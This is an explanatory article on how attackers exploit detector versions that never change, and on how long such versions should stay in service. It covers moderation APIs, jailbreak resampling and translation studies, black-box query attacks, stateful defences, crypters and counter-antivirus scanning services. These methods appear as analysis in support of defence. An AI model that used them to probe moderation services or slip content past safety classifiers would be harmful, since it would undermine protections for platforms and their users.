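# How attackers adapt to detector versions that never change, and how long such versions should stay in service

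## Frozen detectors, pinned versions and deprecation windows

A detector is a program that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Antivirus companies run detectors on files, AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and responses, and universities run them on essays to look for text that a language model wrote. Many providers freeze the versions they release, which means that a version's parameters, rules and threshold do not change while it is in service. Customers then get the same result for the same input from one month to the next. Attackers do too, so they can try inputs until some pass and reuse those for as long as the version runs.

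Developers can call OpenAI's moderation model, for example, through either a pinned version or a rolling alias. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the model on 26 September 2024 as a free service that checks text and images for hate, violence, self-harm and other categories of harm. Customers who use the pinned version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, always call that release. OpenAI calls pinned versions "snapshots", and the model's reference page, OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, explains that they let developers "lock in a specific version" so that its behaviour stays consistent. The rolling alias, omni-moderation-latest, points to the newest version.

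After more than two years, both names appear to lead to the same detector. In May 2026 the reference page listed only one dated snapshot, from 2024, and the alias pointed to it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, still presents that snapshot as the company's moderation model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records no newer snapshot between late May and early November 2026, only a feature, added on 4 June, that returns moderation scores together with generated text. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI's schedule of upcoming shutdowns listed dozens of models but no moderation model. (The company also runs omni-moderation-csam-latest, an image classifier for child sexual abuse material open to approved organisations, but it is not a successor.) By that day the 2024 snapshot had been in service for 783 days, and as far as the public record shows, customers on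 the rolling alias had used the same frozen version as those who pinned it. This may change, since OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that customers may then need to recalibrate their own thresholds.

Customers have good reason to want pinning. Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, never offered it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues object that users could neither see the retraining happen nor stay on the old model. They do not object to the retraining itself, because slurs and coded language change.

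### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

OpenAI's moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag for the whole input. A threshold turns each score into a flag. Developers can use OpenAI's flags or apply their own thresholds to the scores.

Wherever the threshold sits, a detector makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless input that the detector flags, and a false negative is an unwanted input that passes. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 messages a day, 50 of them threats. With invented but plausible scores, three thresholds might give these results:

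| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats that pass (false negatives) | Harmless messages flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 | 2 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 15 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids flagging 32 innocent writers a day but lets ten more threats through. Lowering it to 0.3 catches nearly every threat, but then seven in ten flags are mistakes. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some threats score lower than some harmless messages.

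Real detectors have the same overlap, and its size varies by category. For each category, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes across all thresholds how well a detector catches unwanted inputs without flagging harmless ones. A perfect detector scores 1. The 2024 snapshot scores 0.950 on sexual content and 0.637 on threatening harassment. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model in September 2024, so the figures it published in June 2026 describe how the detector performed before anyone outside the company had spent time trying to evade it.

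An evasion is an input that the detector should flag but doesn't, and that still serves the attacker's purpose. Every evasion is a false negative, but most false negatives are accidents, which may go unnoticed. A threat softened until no reader would recognize it as a threat is not an evasion, even though it gets past the detector, because it no longer serves the attacker's purpose.

Attackers find evasions by probing, or sending inputs to a detector or a copy of it to learn which ones pass. How much they must lower a score depends on the threshold. A threat that scores 0.83 needs only a small change to get below 0.8, but a large one to get below 0.3. Since customers of one hosted version can choose different thresholds, a message that scores 0.45 may pass on one site and fail on another, while a message that scores 0.05 passes almost everywhere.

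### The life of a version

A detector version's life includes six events: its release, the first evasion, the arrival of a successor, the provider's announcement that it will retire the version, the departure of the last customer, and the shutdown. OpenAI's text-moderation-007, the predecessor of its current model, has been through all six. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced its release, the company's September 2024 post introduced its successor, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates of the retirement notice and the shutdown.

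| Event | text-moderation-007 | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 25 January 2024 | 0 |
| First evasion | unknown | unknown |
| Successor available | 26 September 2024 | 245 |
| Retirement announced | 28 April 2025 | 459 |
| Last customer moved | unknown; 27 October 2025 at the latest | at most 641 |
| Shutdown | 27 October 2025 | 641 |

The first evasion could come at any point in the sequence. Attackers rarely announce an evasion, and if a trick that worked on the previous version still works on the new one, the first evasion falls on the day of release.

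The service life, L, runs from a version's release to its shutdown, which took 641 days in this timeline. The deprecation window, W, also called the notice period, runs from the announcement of retirement to the shutdown, here 182 days. Customers mostly care about W, because it is the time they have to test a replacement and switch. Attackers can use all of L, even after a better model arrives. Text-moderation-007 and its successor ran side by side for 396 days, and during that time an evasion of the old version still worked on any site that had not yet switched.

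Halving OpenAI's notice period from 182 days to 91, with the same announcement date, would have cut the service life by only 14%, from 641 days to 550, because most of the exposure came before the announcement. A provider that wants to reduce that exposure has to announce retirements earlier, whatever length of notice it then gives (OpenAI's usual minimum is six months).

Rolling aliases can be retired along with the versions they point to. OpenAI pointed two of them, text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable, at text-moderation-007 on the day of its release, and later shut down all three together. It recommended omni-moderation as the replacement for each, so even customers who had asked for the latest model had to change the name in their code. In the same January 2024 post, though, OpenAI said that customers who called its language model through the alias gpt-3.5-turbo would move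 to the new release automatically two weeks after launch.

### Who can end a version's service

A shutdown date means something only if the provider can enforce it, and that depends on where the detector runs.

A hosted detector runs on the provider's computers, and customers send inputs to it. The provider can therefore switch a version off for everyone at once, including attackers. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers customers no direct help with migrating. After that date nobody can probe Perspective, and a way of evading it will be useful only if it also works on another detector.

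Software on customers' own machines is harder to retire. A team at Cisco maintains ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine. Users install the engine and regularly download signatures, the patterns it uses to recognise known malware. The team cannot remove old engines from users' machines, but it can stop sending them new signatures. Under ClamAV's *End of Life (EOL) Policy*, a long-term release gets critical patches for at least three years and signatures for one more year. Version 0.103, released in September 2020, got an extra year. Snyder (2025), in *ClamAV 0.103 past end of life for signature updates*, told users that the team had blocked the version from downloading signatures on 30 September 2025, just over five years after its release.

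An old ClamAV engine's rules keep changing as long as it receives new signatures, so it is not strictly a frozen version. Once the block stops those signatures, the engine still runs with the last ones it received, and an owner who does not upgrade is left with a permanently frozen detector. Leaving old engines connected also has a drawback, because ClamAV tests new signatures for false positives only on its latest release.

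Nobody can take back a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) once they are published. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* offers two safety classifiers for download under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. ROOST, an organisation that helps companies release safety tools as open source, welcomes them in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". ROOST means to reassure defenders, but attackers can keep the models too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, treats this permanence as a risk. For such a detector W means little and L has no end. However, the gpt-oss-safeguard models apply a written policy that each customer supplies, so a customer can change the rules without changing the weights, and an attacker who has the weights may still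 have to guess the policy.

### What attackers know, and what changes without them

Where a detector runs also affects how much an attacker can learn about it. An attacker with black-box access sees only the detector's outputs, while one with white-box access has its parameters or rules. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" only for full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and calls partial knowledge "gray-box". The looser definition is more useful for detectors, because an attacker who can run an exact copy on their own machine has little need of the training data.

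Published weights give everyone white-box access, and an open-source engine with downloadable signatures gives nearly the same. A hosted detector normally gives black-box access, which NIST calls the most practical basis for an attack because it requires only the interface that ordinary customers use. Request limits can be high; in May 2026, OpenAI allowed a free account 5,000 moderation requests a day, or about 1.8 million a year.

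An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to a particular detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, adds the condition that the attacker builds the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, and uses that knowledge. If the defender then modifies the defence, an adaptive attack has to take account of the new one. A frozen version meets the timing condition throughout its time in service. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such defences, calls tests that leave out adaptation "of very limited utility". Good results against a fixed collection of old attacks are therefore weak evidence of how a version will perform over a long service life.

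A frozen detector can also get worse when nobody is attacking it. Concept drift is change over time in the inputs a detector receives, whether or not anyone is trying to evade it. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and describes abrupt drift as the easiest to detect. A new way of packaging legitimate software can raise false positives, and a new slang word for an old insult can raise false negatives even if the people using it aren't trying to evade the detector.

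Research on malware treats deliberate evasion as part of drift. *ADAPT* (2025) attributes drift to both benign and malicious changes, and the malicious ones include the ways malware authors disguise their code to escape detection. A year-to-year fall in a malware detector's accuracy therefore combines the effects of deliberate evasion with those of changes that would have hurt any detector of the same age, so it does not show by itself how quickly attackers adapted to that version.

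Setting a version's service life requires knowing how fast attackers evade a detector that does not change, and the benefits and burdens of replacing it. λ measures this speed as the chance per day that attackers find a reusable evasion of a version they have not yet evaded. The burden of replacement falls largely on customers, who must test the new version and adjust to it. The benefit depends on ρ, the share of evasions found on one version that still work on its successor. If ρ is close to 0, each release makes attackers start over, but if it is close to 1, even weekly releases would leave their stock of evasions almost intact.

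## How probing finds one mistake and repetition exploits it

The simplest attack on a frozen detector requires no knowledge of how it works. The attacker submits unwanted inputs, without disguising them, until one passes, then submits that one repeatedly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this the test set attack, because the inputs could come from a test set, the labelled examples that researchers hold back to measure a classifier's accuracy. They checked published defences for image classifiers against this attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because it made some errors on its test set, and many made more errors than a classifier with no defence.

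Some people carry out the attack for fun. Not Hotdog is a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of users posting its mistakes online, including photos of a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably had no expertise in machine learning.

Most accuracy figures are based on the assumption that test inputs arrive independently of one another, as Goodfellow (2019) notes in *A Research Agenda*. An attacker who has found one mistake can break that assumption by sending only copies of it. A detector that misses 2% of unwanted inputs in testing may then miss nearly all of what this attacker sends.

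### The arithmetic of a repeated mistake

Let r be the detector's error rate on the inputs the attacker tries, and m the total number of tries. For an attacker who sends only unwanted inputs, r is the share of them that pass. If every try has the same chance of passing and no result affects the next, the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. After that every copy passes a frozen version, so the error rate over all m tries is roughly

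(m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow's example uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. A classifier with r = 0.02 gets one image in fifty wrong. An attacker with 10,000 tries needs about 50 to find a mistake and repeats it on the other 9,950, raising the total error rate to about 99.5%.

Better accuracy delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. Halving the error rate per try, r, doubles the average wait for the first mistake, but for any r above zero the total error rate approaches 100% as the number of tries, m, grows. Goodfellow calculates that keeping the total error rate to 5% over 10,000 tries would require an r of roughly 0.0001. He doubts that any classifier could be that accurate on many tasks, because some inputs are too ambiguous for anyone to label reliably.

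Even that target is too lenient. The formula subtracts the average wait, which includes waits longer than 10,000 tries, as though an attacker who ran out of tries could have a negative number of successes. Averaging over lucky and unlucky attackers properly gives an expected error rate of

1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

For r = 0.02, this changes almost nothing. For r = 0.0001, the expected error rate is about 37%, because 63% of attackers find a mistake within their 10,000 tries, some of them early. Keeping the expected error rate to 5% requires an r of about 0.00001, or one mistake in 100,000.

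Goodfellow also considers attackers who need a particular wrong answer. That answer is much harder to get from a speech recogniser, which can output a vast number of sentences. A detector has only two answers, so any mistake on an unwanted input gives the attacker the answer they need.

### Defences against repetition

Adversarial training adds manipulated inputs to a classifier's training data so that it learns to classify them correctly. This can make small manipulations less effective, but Goodfellow points out that it generally doesn't improve performance on ordinary inputs and may worsen it. A classifier trained this way still repeats a mistake as reliably as any other classifier once an attacker has found it. The same objection applies to certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the result.

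Randomising a detector's outputs, so that the same input may pass on one try and fail on the next, gives limited protection. Goodfellow (2018), in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, listed models that do not keep making the same mistake on the same input among those to prefer for security. The 2019 paper finds that such randomness can lower attackers' long-run success rate from 100% to about 50%, but no further. Attackers can no longer trust a single success, so they have to estimate how often each candidate passes and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But if even one unwanted input is more likely to pass than to fail, they can keep using it and succeed more than half the time.

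Randomness can also help attackers who need to succeed only once. If a randomised detector flags an input with probability p on each try, the chance that it flags all of N submissions is p^N. At p = 0.9, someone who submits the same file 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through, whereas a deterministic detector that flags the file once will flag it every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor". They tested a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy fell as attackers resubmitted the same images when it drew fresh noise for each query, but stayed level when it reused the same noise.

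Chatbots have the same weakness because they normally choose their words with some randomness. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open-weight language model. A second language model, acting as judge, counted no successes with one response per request, but at least one success for half the requests with 100 responses each. Part of that increase may come from the judge's errors, since it had 100 chances to be wrong about each request.

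Whether randomness helps depends on what the attacker needs. A spammer who must deliver a million copies cares about the share that get through, while someone trying to get one piece of malware onto one machine needs to succeed only once.

Goodfellow also considers abstention, in which the classifier declines to answer on some inputs. If it declines on many of the inputs it would have got wrong, r falls but stays above zero. An attacker who finds one of the remaining mistakes can still repeat it.

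With all of these defences, the classifier's behaviour stays the same from one query to the next. The memorisation defence changes it after each new input, because the classifier stores every input it receives and abstains on any repeat. An attacker can therefore use each mistake only once. In the CIFAR-10 example, 10,000 different images would produce about 200 mistakes, compared with more than 9,900 from repetition. A spam filter can block any message it abstains on, so the attacker gains nothing by sending copies.

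Goodfellow presents memorisation as a demonstration and calls it impractical for real use. One difficulty is that honest users repeat inputs too. If a company sends the same legitimate email to two people and both their mail programs check it with the same server, the second check looks like a repeated attack. Customers who pin a version would also lose the consistency they pinned it for, because the detector could answer the same input differently the second time even though its parameters stayed frozen.

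Attackers can get around exact matching by adding a little noise to each copy, and defenders can respond by rejecting close matches as well. Goodfellow predicted this contest but left it for others to pursue. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking it for sequences that seem intended to produce an evasion. They also introduced query blinding, a way to get around this defence. According to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), early defences of this kind assumed that the defender could link queries to individual attackers and that those attackers rarely cooperated.

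A later system, Blacklight, compared queries without needing to know who sent them, and at first it stopped the best attacks available. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes attacks in which the attacker uses the first queries to work out what the defence treats as similar, then makes later queries just different enough to avoid being matched. Against several recent defences, the attacks' success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100%.

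Looser matching also produces more false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate a defence of this kind can achieve at a given false positive rate. In tests reported in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), Blacklight flagged every sequence of highly similar images, including harmless ones such as successive stills from a camera. Adding a second check removed the false alarms on all 300 harmless sequences tested, so the trade-off is less severe for a defence that checks more than similarity.

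### Attackers with their own copy

With white-box access, attackers can do all their searching offline on their own copy of the detector. If the detector never changes, they need to find only one mistake, and then every input they send to the real one passes. The provider sees no failed attempts, so it has no early chance to notice the attack.

An attacker with white-box access can also defeat a detector that stores its inputs. To get 10,000 successes, the attacker can find 10,000 different inputs that the detector gets wrong and send each one once. At r = 0.02 this takes about 500,000 offline tries, and the real detector then gets every input wrong. An attacker with only black-box access does worse, because most of the different inputs they send to the real detector would fail.

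Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model, even a randomised one, is a "sitting duck" once an attacker finds a weak point, and recommends models whose decisions keep changing while in service. Ideally, the changes would be so hard to predict that an attacker who had once seen the whole model would soon lose track of it. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses this idea to defend electricity networks, with a pool of detector models that operators periodically update.

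A recent test on language models supports the recommendation, though the size of the benefit varied by model. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that turns each successful attack it recognises into a written rule. The researchers tested it against X-Teaming, an automated attack that revises its prompts after each failure. On the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, 7.8% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 35.2% against the best fixed defence. The gap was much smaller on two other models, at 8.5% against 10.1% and 10.5% against 13.9%. The defence depends on a judge to recognise successful attacks, so it adds no rules for those the judge misses.

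A provider that replaces one frozen version with another changes its detector in large, infrequent steps. Between steps, attackers face the fixed target that Goodfellow describes, so it matters how long each version stays in service.

### From tries to days

Goodfellow counts tries rather than days, but mentions that a fuller analysis could include how long a classifier stays in service. Adding time is simple. The formulas here are derived from Goodfellow's model and do not appear in the paper.

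Suppose attackers together make Q tries a day. By day t they have made Qt tries, and the chance that all of them failed is (1 − r)^(Qt). The chance that at least one succeeded is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^(Qt)

On any single day, the chance of finding a first mistake in a version that nobody has yet evaded is 1 − (1 − r)^Q. When rQ is well below 1, this is close to rQ, which gives an estimate of the evasion rate:

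λ ≈ rQ

The average wait is then about 1/(rQ) days. For example, at r = 0.0001 and 100 tries a day, λ is about 0.01 and the average wait is 100 days. Doubling the number of tries changes λ as much as doubling the error rate, which is why providers limit queries.

The table shows the model's predictions for an attacker making 5,000 tries a day, OpenAI's limit for free moderation accounts in May 2026. The last two columns use the notice period and the service life of text-moderation-007.

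| Error rate r | λ per day | Evaded by day 30 | Evaded by day 182 | Evaded by day 641 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005 | 14% | 60% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0005 | 1.5% | 9% | 27% |

These error rates are far lower than those of ordinary detectors. At r = 0.02, the same attacker would find a mistake after about a quarter of an hour. Taken literally, the model predicts that attackers will find a mistake in almost every detector open to free queries on its first day. Whether this happens depends on how well r and Q describe what real attackers do.

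### Why one error rate is not enough

In the model, every try has the same chance of success. This is reasonable for attackers who draw fresh inputs from a large supply and don't care which one passes, but not for someone who has to get one particular message or program through, because some are much harder to pass off as harmless than others.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts to make chatbots comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of success within k tries followed the expected formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is that prompt's chance of success on a single try. The average over all prompts rose much more slowly, because a minority had extremely small values of p and needed a great many tries. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact shape of the average curve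 but also attributes it to differences between prompts.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of all attackers have material that passes once in 100 tries, and the other half have material that passes once in 10,000. Using the average r, about 0.005, the formula predicts that 99% of attackers will succeed within 1,000 tries. Only about 55% will, because nearly all of the first group succeed but fewer than one in ten of the second group do. A single λ therefore overstates how soon a typical attacker with a fixed goal gets through, but not how soon the first attacker does, since that depends mostly on the easiest material.

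*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the overall risk from a large number of queries often comes mainly from the few most likely to succeed, and that the success rates of those few grow predictably with the number of queries. This matters to providers because a test with 1,000 inputs cannot directly measure an error rate of one in a million. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is impressive for rare events, but a tenfold error in r also makes the expected wait wrong by a factor of ten, enough to turn 20 days into 200. The forecasts also assume that attackers do not adapt.

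An attacker's tries may be related. If a detector reacts to one phrase in a threat, fifty rewordings that keep the phrase will probably all fail, and the attacker will learn little more from them than from one.

### Mistakes that attackers cannot use

Many inputs that pass are useless to the attacker, so they do not count as evasions. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, gets past a chatbot's refusals. The method worked in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. On one chatbot, 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

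The stricter judge may have missed some useful answers, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a disagreement between two measures does not show which is wrong. Still, the example shows that a raw pass rate can greatly overstate the danger. If only a share u of passing inputs are useful, λ is closer to urQ. With u at about 3%, the average wait is more than thirty times as long.

The size of this correction depends on the attacker's goal. Altered malware still has to work, and an altered advert still has to be readable, but a political troll with thousands of possible fake images can use almost any that gets past the detector.

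### Guided search

Most serious attackers use each result to choose the next input rather than trying inputs at random. This can work even if the detector reveals only whether it flagged something. A typical method for images starts with one picture that the detector flags and another that passes. The attacker blends the two and repeatedly halves the gap between a blend that passes and one that is flagged, until they reach the boundary between them. They then move along the boundary, looking for a passing image that is closer to the flagged original.

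*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. Later attacks needed thousands or hundreds. In the paper's own tests on an image classifier, the attack that used the fewest queries needed a median of 328. Cruder methods can work too. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across images of handwritten digits and submitted them to a classifier that had resisted many attempts to break it with small changes. The median number of queries before it made a mistake was 6.

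If a guided search needs about N queries, an attacker who makes Q queries a day needs about N/Q days, whatever the detector's error rate on ordinary inputs. At 5,000 queries a day, for example, a search that needs 328 queries takes about an hour and a half. The daily chance of success starts low and rises as the attacker learns, but a constant λ can still serve as an average over many attackers who start at different times.

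### When failed tries are costly

The model also has no penalty for failed tries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for many real systems, where a flagged upload can lead to a suspended account. They score an attack by counting a small penalty for every query, plus a much larger one for each flagged query. The guided attacks scored badly because the detector flagged at least half of their queries, and 84% for one of them.

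Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the example of the social network X, which lets an account post up to 2,400 times a day but suspends it after about 5 to 10 violations. If the detector flags half of an attacker's posts and the limit is 10 violations, the account lasts for about 20 posts. The unguided test set attack uses up accounts faster because nearly all of its tries fail. With r = 0.02 and a limit of 10 violations, each account has an 18% chance of finding a mistake before it is suspended, so an attacker would need five or six accounts on average. With r = 0.0001, they would need about 1,000.

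Attackers can also adapt to penalties by approaching the boundary in small steps from the side that passes, instead of halving the gap, so that only the last step is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 this way, but one version made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. Salmani and colleagues note that the unflagged queries add up. On X, a million unflagged posts would take about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one at each daily limit, while 100 flagged posts would use up only 10 accounts. Their method balances the burden of flagged and unflagged queries, and reduced the total burden by up to 40% in some settings.

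Goodfellow uses two contrasting cases to show why penalties matter. In one, a guard at the door of a secure building photographs each visitor, and a face recognition system checks the photo against a list of people allowed in. An intruder wearing glasses patterned to fool the system has to turn up in person and may be arrested if the glasses fail. Because Q is tiny and any failure may end the attack, a low error rate deters intruders.

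In the other, a website uses a detector to identify faked images. Attackers can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones it flags and lose nothing when they fail. Almost any damaging fake will do, so u is high as well. A detector that is 99% accurate in testing may offer little protection, and Goodfellow adds that a fake that passes may be more believable than it would be if the site had no detector.

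A detector that is risky to probe where it is deployed can be safe to probe elsewhere. If the face recognition system is a commercial product, intruders can buy a copy and test glasses at home until they find a pair that works, although they still need someone whose face the glasses work on. Likewise, a website may ban users the first time they post something harmful, but if it relies on a moderation service that anyone can call, attackers can test text on the service directly and post only what passes. Customers are expected to send the service harmful text, so a flagged query does not by itself look like an attack.

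## Malware detectors left without updates

Testing labs have frozen antivirus products and used them to scan newer malware, and researchers have run malware classifiers on files from years after their training. Detection usually falls over time. It is harder to say how much of the fall comes from concept drift and how much from deliberate evasion.

An experiment to separate drift from adaptation would use two detectors of the same age, trained on the same files, and let malware authors test their work against only one. The untested detector's decline would measure drift, and any extra decline in the tested one would measure adaptation. The main studies of malware detection include no such pair, because researchers cannot control which detectors real malware authors test against. But some studies hold one of the two causes nearly constant, and police investigations have documented how malware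 authors test files before release.

### Byte signatures and variants

A byte signature is a sequence of bytes that analysts have found in a malicious file and do not expect to find in harmless ones. The scanner flags any file that contains the sequence. This method is fast and precise, but it depends on details that may have little to do with what the malware does.

A program file stores its instructions as numbers. On an Intel processor, a program can set the register EAX (a small storage slot inside the processor) to zero with the five bytes B8 00 00 00 00 or with the two bytes 31 C0. Suppose a scanner's signature, the byte sequence it searches for, includes the five-byte form. If the malware's author switches to the two-byte form and rebuilds the file, the malware works as before, but the scanner no longer finds the sequence and lets the file through. An analyst could write a looser signature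 that accepts either form, but looser signatures match more harmless programs, and the author can always change something else.

In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) trace the contest between attackers and antivirus companies back to the 1990s. Attackers responded to signatures with variants, files built from the same source but with different bytes. When analysts could no longer write signatures fast enough, antivirus companies added heuristics, rules that flag suspicious traits such as signs of disguised code. Machine learning came later, and current products combine all three methods.

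A crypter lets a malware author produce new variants without rewriting the malware. It encrypts the malware and attaches a short routine that decrypts it when the file runs. Encrypting with a new key changes almost every byte of the encrypted part. The decryption routine has to stay unencrypted, so security products often flag that instead. Botacin and colleagues found samples with labels such as "Packed", which describe the wrapper and not the malware inside. Some makers of harmless software also wrap their files, so flagging the wrapper causes false positives.

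Signatures, heuristics and classifiers age differently in a product that no longer gets updates. A signature still catches the files that analysts wrote it for, but it misses variants that lack the sequence it matches, and these get past signature checks until someone adds a new signature. Heuristics and classifiers can flag files that no analyst has seen, so an old product relies mostly on them to detect new malware.

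### Testing malware before release

Malware authors who can produce endless variants still need to know which ones evade detection. They can find out through counter-antivirus services, which scan a file with many antivirus products at once and keep the results private. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* describes an early example, which opened in 2009 and went offline in May 2017 after the arrest of two suspects. Users scanned their malware there, altered it and scanned it again. Legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with antivirus companies, but Scan4You promised its users not to, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

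AVCheck offered the same service until 2025. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. Archived copies of the site, which The Hacker News examined, advertised scans with 26 antivirus engines. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* reports that the scans did not alert the engines' makers. heise online's *Operation Endgame* contrasts AVCheck with VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. VirusTotal stores every file, so an author who tests malware there gives defenders a sample, which AVCheck's customers paid to avoid.

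A malware author could upload a file, see which engines flagged it, run it through a crypter again and repeat until none flagged it. The antivirus companies never saw the failed attempts, so this black-box probing gave the author the main advantage of owning a copy of the detector.

American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck on 27 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that they took four domains, including sites that sold crypting, and a server. Investigators had made undercover purchases to confirm what the services were for, and court documents allege links to ransomware groups. Dutch police also set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users. In January 2026, police arrested a 33-year-old Dutch man at Amsterdam's airport on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service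 Shut Down* (2026).

The security company eSentire told The Hacker News that criminals had moved to other scanning sites after the AVCheck seizure, and named five. It also found that the sellers of one crypter cited AVCheck results to advertise it as fully undetected, although several products on VirusTotal detected it. The engines on the two sites may have run with different settings, or antivirus companies may have added detections after the AVCheck scans. In the second case, updates made the clean results obsolete, but the results would have stayed valid for a product that no longer received updates.

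These cases are direct evidence of adaptation, because people paid to find out which files passed and changed the ones that failed. They do not give a value for λ, because the official statements omit how many tries a typical author needed and how long a successful file kept passing.

### Retrospective tests

In a retrospective test, a lab stops updating antivirus products on a chosen date, collects malware that appears afterwards, and scans it with the old versions. The independent lab AV-Comparatives ran such tests regularly in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and published two rounds in 2009.

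| Published | Products | New malware scanned | Best reported detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 16, without updates after 9 February | Samples from 9 to 16 February | Avira 69%, Microsoft 60% |
| November 2009 | 16, also without updates | More than 23,000 samples from one week in August | Avira 74%, G Data 66%, Kaspersky 64%, ESET 60% |

Softpedia gives the dates and rates for the first round, and Microsoft confirmed its own result, the second best of the 16 products. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) describes the samples in the second round, and Icrontic gives the rates. In the February test, even the best product missed 31% of malware that appeared within a week after its last update, and the second best missed 40%.

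Avira led in detection, but Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reports that the lab denied Avira its top award in both May and November because of false positives. Microsoft detected less but had the fewest false positives in the May round.

The gap between freezing and testing was even shorter in AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012), which used products with their updates of 1 March 2012 and 4,138 malware variants that appeared around the following day. That round also ran the malware to see whether the products would stop it by its behaviour. Earlier rounds did not, so AV-Comparatives told anyone republishing the results of its *Anti-Virus Comparative* (2010) to mention that the products had other protections too. The 2009 rates cover only scans of files at rest, without online lookups. They show how heuristics of that period performed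 and do not predict how a current product would do without updates.

Typical Windows programs changed little between 9 and 16 February 2009, so the misses probably owe more to how malware authors work than to ordinary drift. Malware authors constantly release new variants, and those who test their files first release only the ones that current products miss. But the lab did not record which authors had tested their files, and some samples may have escaped detection simply because they belonged to new families (groups of malware with a common origin) that no heuristic happened to cover.

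The tests also used only new malware, so they do not measure how often a week-old product would fail in ordinary use, where people also encounter older files that signatures match. They do not show how detection changes after the first week either. A product that detects 69% of new malware in its first week might detect 65% or 20% after a year, and measuring this would require a longer freeze.

### Files that every product missed at first

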